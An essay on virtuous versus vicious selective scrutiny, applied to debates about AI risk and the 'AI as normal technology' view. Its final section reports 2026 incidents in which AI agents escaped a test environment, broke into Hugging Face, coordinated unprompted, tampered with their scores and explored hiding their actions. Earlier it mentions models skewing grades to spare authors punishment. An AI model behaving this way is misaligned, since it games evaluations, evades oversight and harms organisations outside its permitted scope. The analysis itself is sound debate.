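In *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny*, Myers accepts Kelly's defence of unequal scrutiny only when the scrutiny is what Myers calls virtuous. A virtuous critic examines evidence against her view generously enough that there is a "very real possibility" it will lower her confidence. A vicious critic has already made up her mind and goes through the motions of examining the evidence, while fooling herself that she is being fair.

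Myers argues that vicious scrutiny is irrational for the same reasons as dismissing evidence unread. Although vicious critics read the evidence, they too stay ignorant of things that might have changed their minds and fail to use all the evidence available to them. They can also predict which evidence they will reject, knowing only which side it favours.

Suppose an analogy is sound, but each hour spent examining it has a 10 per cent chance of turning up an objection that looks good and isn't. A critic who allows herself one hour will wrongly reject the analogy one time in ten. A critic who keeps going until she has an objection will find one within ten hours 65 per cent of the time, within twenty hours 88 per cent, and eventually always. Because she would have found an objection whether or not the analogy was sound, finding one is no evidence against it.

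Kelly could reply that if the objection points to a real flaw, other people can check it and the analogy is still flawed. He would be right, so Myers's distinction is more useful for judging what a search is worth than for judging a particular objection.

Very low priors can also make justified scrutiny look motivated. Someone who examines Zeno's argument against motion has almost no chance of being persuaded by it, and that is not a fault in her. Similarly, a reader with a very low prior can give an analogy its full weight and still seem, to an opponent, not to have changed her view at all.

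A more serious difficulty is that, on Myers's description, vicious critics fool themselves. If so, a critic's sincere statement that she had an open mind is weak evidence, and her record is better. Suppose she has examined twenty hostile analogies, and a fair reader would have had a one in five chance of conceding something on each. The chance that a fair reader would concede nothing on any of them is about 1 per cent. A fair reader would usually concede nothing on a single analogy, so one refusal to concede is little evidence of bias.

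Some critics publicly acknowledge evidence against their own arguments. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the writer reposted the review, they told readers about a new result from Anthropic that seemed to count against that argument. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. About 74 per cent of the grades were positive when the models were told that a negative grade would get a transcript's author "punished", compared with 3 per cent when they were told that a positive grade would. The result doesn't prove that the models want anything, since they may only have been imitating the way decent people behave in stories, but a critic with a closed mind probably would not have mentioned it.

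### Four steps

A critic can't inspect her own motives reliably, but she can make a motivated standard harder to keep up:

1. Name the ground for being strict, if possible before reading the analogy.
2. Write down the claim at its true strength.
3. Swap the camps while keeping the claim, the prior, the costs and the weight of the analogy fixed, and see whether the standard survives.
4. Search at least one analogy on her own side with equal effort.

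Naming the ground for stricter scrutiny exposes complaints that aren't grounds, such as finding the other side tiresome. It also makes it harder to slip from one kind of strictness to another. If the official with the two memos writes "I doubted this from the start", she can see that this is a reason to spend longer on the memo but not to mark it down. She could still choose a ground after she has already been strict, and she would probably find one. Writing down any ground that points the other way reduces that danger. If she is strict with the chimpanzee memo because a catastrophe is improbable, the harm a catastrophe would do may be a reason to be strict with the case for release.

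Writing the claim down catches people who move between "could" and "will", and critics who attack a stronger claim than anyone has made. This method works badly when speakers haven't decided how much they are claiming. An unsympathetic reader may summarize the claim unsympathetically without meaning to, so the best check is whether the other side accepts the wording.

Applying the same standard to the other camp exposes an isolated demand for rigor. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, did this in reply to a reviewer who had divided the argument for AI doom into five stages, estimated each, and multiplied the results to get a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Harms applied the same method to survival. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive each year, and 99 per cent sounds like a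 reasonable guess for any one of them. Multiplying these gives a 63 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. Anyone who rejects this calculation has reason to check how the reviewer's stage estimates were chosen.

Swapping the camps in an argument is a misleading test of bias if it also changes the claim. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* recommends replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in the argument for catastrophe, and remarks that the argument then seems much more plausible. But these are different predictions, and one may be more likely than the other to begin with. Both could also come true, because, as the article acknowledges, an AI that can help design vaccines may also help somebody design a virus. To test his own standard, the writer would have to ask whether he demands as much support for the claim that AI will probably save us as for the claim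 that it will probably destroy us.

Even a proper swap depends on the critic's guess about how she would judge an argument that helped her. The experiments on biased evaluation give little reason to trust that guess, and intelligence may not help. Skeptic's *The Selective Rationality Trap* describes research by the political scientist Dan Kahan, who found that people with higher cognitive ability are often better at rationalizing the beliefs that suit their group. Such people will be good at explaining why the swapped case is different. The swap also doesn't test the critic's estimates of the prior and the costs. If she thinks the risk is 0.1 per cent only because she has read only optimists, her standard will still pass the test.

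Checking her own side's analogies can reveal flaws that nobody in her camp had a reason to look for. A commenter on *Ideological Bayesians* points out that people's choice of what to look at can be enough to polarize them.

Equal time isn't quite equal effort, though, because someone who hopes to find no flaws in an analogy that favors her side can spend an hour on it without trying very hard. She will usually do better to read the best objection the other camp has published. One search won't tell her much about her side as a whole, but it can stop her from relying on a particular bad analogy.

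### The chimpanzee and the retriever again

A critic who fears AI might object at length to the retriever analogy but raise no objection to the chimpanzee analogy. She might explain that the chimpanzee analogy shows only what can happen, while the retriever analogy is meant to reassure people.

Cotra and Barnett each said only what could happen, so their claims are much alike when stated no more strongly than they were made. The critic's reason for stricter scrutiny therefore doesn't apply to Barnett's use of the retriever.

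She might appeal to one of the other grounds. If she thinks a good outcome is improbable, she has a reason to scrutinize the retriever analogy more closely. The harm false reassurance could do gives her less of a reason, because hardly anyone would release a dangerous system because of an analogy to dogs. As for weight, Cotra and Barnett both rely on more than an animal analogy.

Then she imagines the camps swapped. Her main objection to the dog analogy is that people bred dogs for their temperament. A critic from the other camp could object just as confidently that nobody bred chimpanzees for theirs. Until somebody settles how closely AI training resembles breeding, she can't count this difference against only one of the analogies.

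Finally, she spends an hour scrutinizing the chimpanzee analogy, as she did with the retriever. She may notice that a chimpanzee inherits its impulses from wild ancestors that had nothing to do with people, whereas a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing. Somebody who likes the retriever analogy should scrutinize it in the same way, and may notice that a dog never gets the chance to take over the household. A retriever's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with much more power than its owners, which was Cotra's original worry. This is a better objection than the one about breeding, because it holds even if AI training closely resembles breeding.

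Her extra hours on the retriever hold up under this examination because her prior justified them, but her impression that one analogy is insightful and the other absurd does not.

### Is current safety work enough?

The steps are more useful for a 2025 online exchange about MacAskill's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Defending the review, he asked how anyone could be so confident that all the safety work people do now will be insufficient, and that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful difference to the risk. He was taking into account help from AI systems of roughly human ability, and extra time gained by controlling misaligned AIs or making deals with them.

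A respondent wanted to "flip this completely" and asked why anyone should be so confident that the same work will be sufficient and a moratorium unnecessary. The respondent and the person they were answering each added that they still didn't see the case for the other view.

MacAskill and his respondent are each asking for proof of a very strong claim. Both demands are reasonable, and each would be right to reject the claim the other asked about, so neither is necessarily dodging the burden of proof.

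Writing down what the two of them believe shows why they were getting nowhere.

| Claim | Who makes it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Only a moratorium would make a meaningful difference | Yudkowsky and Soares, as MacAskill reads them | Reason to think every other measure fails |
| Current work will be enough without a moratorium | Neither MacAskill nor the respondent | Reason to think the work covers every serious danger |
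| Many other measures would each help a bit | MacAskill | Evidence that some of them work to some extent |
| Those measures would leave the risk of a takeover above half | The respondent | An estimate of what they would achieve together |

MacAskill doesn't think current work is certain to be enough, and says having the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable. So the respondent's question was fair, but it didn't address his view. MacAskill's question didn't quite address the respondent's view either, since someone can think the risk will stay above 50% and still think other things make some difference.

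The respondent and MacAskill also use "insufficient" differently. The respondent wants the risk brought down to something like "a comfortable 0.1%", while MacAskill is asking whether the work makes a meaningful difference. If the work cut the risk from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, the respondent would call it insufficient and MacAskill would call it an enormous gain, and each would be right in their own sense of the word.

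Swapping the camps is awkward for both. If the test is getting the risk down to 0.1 per cent, the respondent has to hold a moratorium to the same standard that the other measures failed, and it may fail too, because a government could refuse to join or could cheat. MacAskill favours doing everything that helps a bit on average, and a small chance of a very effective ban does that. Yet his review dismissed the book's proposal partly because it was extremely unlikely to happen. To leave the ban out, he needs his other argument, which is the one worth debating. He argues that campaigning for a ban would get in the way of easier measures, or that a badly run ban would do harm.

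The exchange also shows how hard it is to state an opponent's claim fairly. A colleague of the book's authors thought MacAskill believed that AI companies would probably manage alignment and that governments should more or less leave them alone. MacAskill said he didn't think this at all. A third participant, who knew MacAskill's views, said that people at MIRI often hear "this will probably be fine, because of that" as a guarantee. He had asked some AI models whether the colleague's summary was fair to the review, and the answer was no. The colleague added a correction and an apology, though he still thought that the review had invited the mistake and that few people minded when critics misrepresented MIRI.

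Harms thinks most of the conflict is about whether the current path is sufficient or developers need to brake hard until alignment researchers are less confused. He also says that a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made a mistake. Their confidence comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, which no short book could pass on. Harms, a colleague of theirs, therefore agrees with critics that the book can't justify near-certainty to a newcomer. But he thinks this is a poor objection to the thesis, which could be true even if one book does little to prove it.

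### Near-certain doom and "normal technology"

In the passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. This leaves open whether anyone will build one and whether much better methods could make one safe. But they are nearly certain that everyone would die under those conditions, and that needs a great deal of support.

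The best-known reassuring view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They call AI a tool that we can and should remain in control of, and say this will take neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent, a concept they consider incoherent as usually understood, and they say they don't know what comes after that.

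These positions contradict each other less than their supporters suppose. Someone could accept both, because one is about what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence and the other is a forecast of a world in which nobody has. The disagreement is over whether developers are likely to build a superintelligence soon, and whether ordinary methods of control would work on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe their forecast as the "median outcome" and give no probabilities. That is a modest claim, since the median outcome could be normal even if there were a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Critics can't refute it by describing one frightening scenario. But a median is a weak basis for policy. If the official would order a delay over a 1 per cent chance of disaster, she needs an estimate of how likely the worst outcomes are, which the median doesn't provide.

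So the claim that we can do without drastic policies needs more support than the forecast does. In its support, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. They developed this argument later in 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson asked, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), whether AI is normal. He agreed with them about its slow effects on jobs, but not about its risks. He thought that AI gains dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation.

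In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that restrictions aren't always wrong but need a stronger justification if they are based on anticipated harm, fall on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass the normal process of making laws. They argue from the consequences of error and put the heavier burden on people who want restrictions. Price used the same ground to put the heavier burden on people who dismiss the danger. They can both be right, because Price was asking how probable a danger must be before we take it seriously, and Kapoor and Narayanan were asking what justifies emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure, and say that, done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare.

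Kapoor and Narayanan are also selective about analogies, with some justification. They reject nuclear weapons as a guide to AI policy because those weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, and AI has no such bottleneck. This difference clearly matters to whether governments could enforce a ban. But Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities matters just as clearly to whether people can stay in control of AI as they did of electricity. A critic who treats the uranium difference as decisive should answer Thompson's objection with similar care.

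AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacks the essay more directly, disputing six of its theses. The two objections that matter most here are that controlling AI systems from outside isn't enough if the systems themselves aren't aligned, and that nobody can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority. The second objection has force if the label applies only to harms. Somebody who sets aside an AI catastrophe as speculative should also set aside the universal vaccine that AI might one day design.

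Other critics question motives. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the writer suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because "people would like it to be true", and admits to being one of them. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes the opposite charge, that talk of doom is "mighty convenient" for AI companies because awe attracts funding and an imaginary future distracts from what the companies are doing now. Both may be right about why people find a view attractive. But neither charge identifies a flaw in the view, and each camp can bring one against the other, so the charges don't help us choose between the two views.

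### What the 2026 incidents settled

Until 2026, most arguments about AI systems escaping their developers' control relied on analogies, experiments or imagined scenarios. That July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts tools for machine learning.

In August OpenAI published its own account, and METR and the research firm Redwood Research published theirs. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* summarises the outside investigators' findings. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared discoveries. Some tried to interfere with their scores, and some explored ways to hide what they were doing. Some of their tasks were effectively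 impossible to complete as intended. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, about 1,200 agents were involved, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also broken into other organisations.

Many people doubted that any of this mattered. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic lists three dismissals he had met online: that the whole thing was a marketing stunt, that agents have no intentions and so there is nothing to worry about, and that the models were only acting out the hacker stories in their training data. The stunt theory fits the facts badly, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, as Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* recounts. The other two may well be true, but a company whose servers have been broken into has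 the same problem whether or not the intruder had intentions and wherever it got the idea.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, gives a more careful deflationary reading. He argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted its agents, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. If he is right, the incident is less mysterious than people first thought, but poor restrictions could still lead to another like it.

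AI systems, then, can act together against the limits their developers set, without being told to. This claim no longer needs support from analogies to chimpanzees or evolution. An example from AI itself is better than any analogy, because critics can't object that AI differs from the thing it is being compared to. People who reason that tools never get out of control can no longer rely on their main premise.

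There is also direct evidence that training can produce good behaviour, so that claim doesn't need an analogy, such as the one to retrievers. Developers have trained models that mostly do what people ask, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit alignment methods with much of AI's commercial success.

For these claims, then, the difference between showing that something can happen and showing that it won't gives no further reason to scrutinise either analogy less strictly. Anyone who still cites the chimpanzee when discussing unauthorised behaviour must be using it to argue how likely or serious that behaviour will be. The chimpanzee analogy then has to meet the same standard as the retriever analogy, and a critic can ask whether AI really resembles one animal more than the other.

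The incidents leave open some questions about what is possible. Nobody has seen an AI system take over a country, let alone the world. The agents in the incidents seem to have been trying to do well on their evaluation by means that nobody had allowed, which is different from having lasting goals of their own and hiding them until they are strong enough to act. The analogies with evolution and the chimpanzee were mainly about goals, so they may still be useful on that question.

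Using the incidents to predict what more powerful systems will do is also an argument by analogy, with today's agents as the source. The obvious difference is that future systems will be more capable, and people disagree about what that difference implies. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say the incidents support their view that change will be continuous, because the agents' behaviour came to light and provoked a fierce reaction while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Cotra, who helped to write the outside investigators' report, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought future agents might hide better, and wasn't sure there would be another warning as clear.

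Both sides expected trouble to show up early, so the incident does little to decide between them. Suppose the incident was 60 per cent likely if Cotra's fears are justified and 40 per cent likely if they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a worried expert's estimate from 20 to 27 per cent and a sceptic's from 0.12 to 0.18 per cent. A second incident that people discovered only after it had done serious harm would be much stronger evidence for Cotra, and several years of incidents that companies caught early and stopped would be evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan.

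Kapoor and Narayanan have already conceded being too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they paid too little attention to how uneven AI abilities are, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields like cybersecurity. They say that whether companies now change their behaviour will test how useful their framework is. Myers would presumably approve of their naming something that could count against them.

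Most of the remaining dispute is about likelihood. Kapoor and Narayanan say that OpenAI failed to use known methods of control that would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they are cautiously optimistic that such methods can keep up with more capable agents if people invest in them. The AI Futures Project's critics doubt that control will be enough without alignment. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable". Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which reports Hinton's remark, says the real argument is about framing and that the industry has been allowed to set the terms. But a reader deciding whether to support a ban or a testing regime still has to ask how likely each outcome is.

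People have already started to answer with new analogies. Silicon Prairies compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a program that a Cornell graduate student released in 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made the worm spread out of control and disable about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The accident pushed governments and companies to prepare for deliberate attacks, and Silicon Prairies suggests we should even welcome incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan also think the worm is a good analogy for what may soon happen in cybersecurity.

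On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story of OpenAI's agents as the rise and fall of AI "civilisations". Readers accused him of treating software as if it were human, according to The Indian Express article *AI's dangers are real. But are we asking the right questions?*

A critic who objects to one of these comparisons should spend as long examining the other. "Civilisation" suggests shared purposes that outlast any member, and agents that banded together to get through a test may have had no such purposes. The worm slowed thousands of computers to a halt, so everyone knew within hours that something was wrong. If future agents learn to hide, as Cotra fears, there may be no such warning, which would weaken the hope that people will learn from small disasters before a large one.
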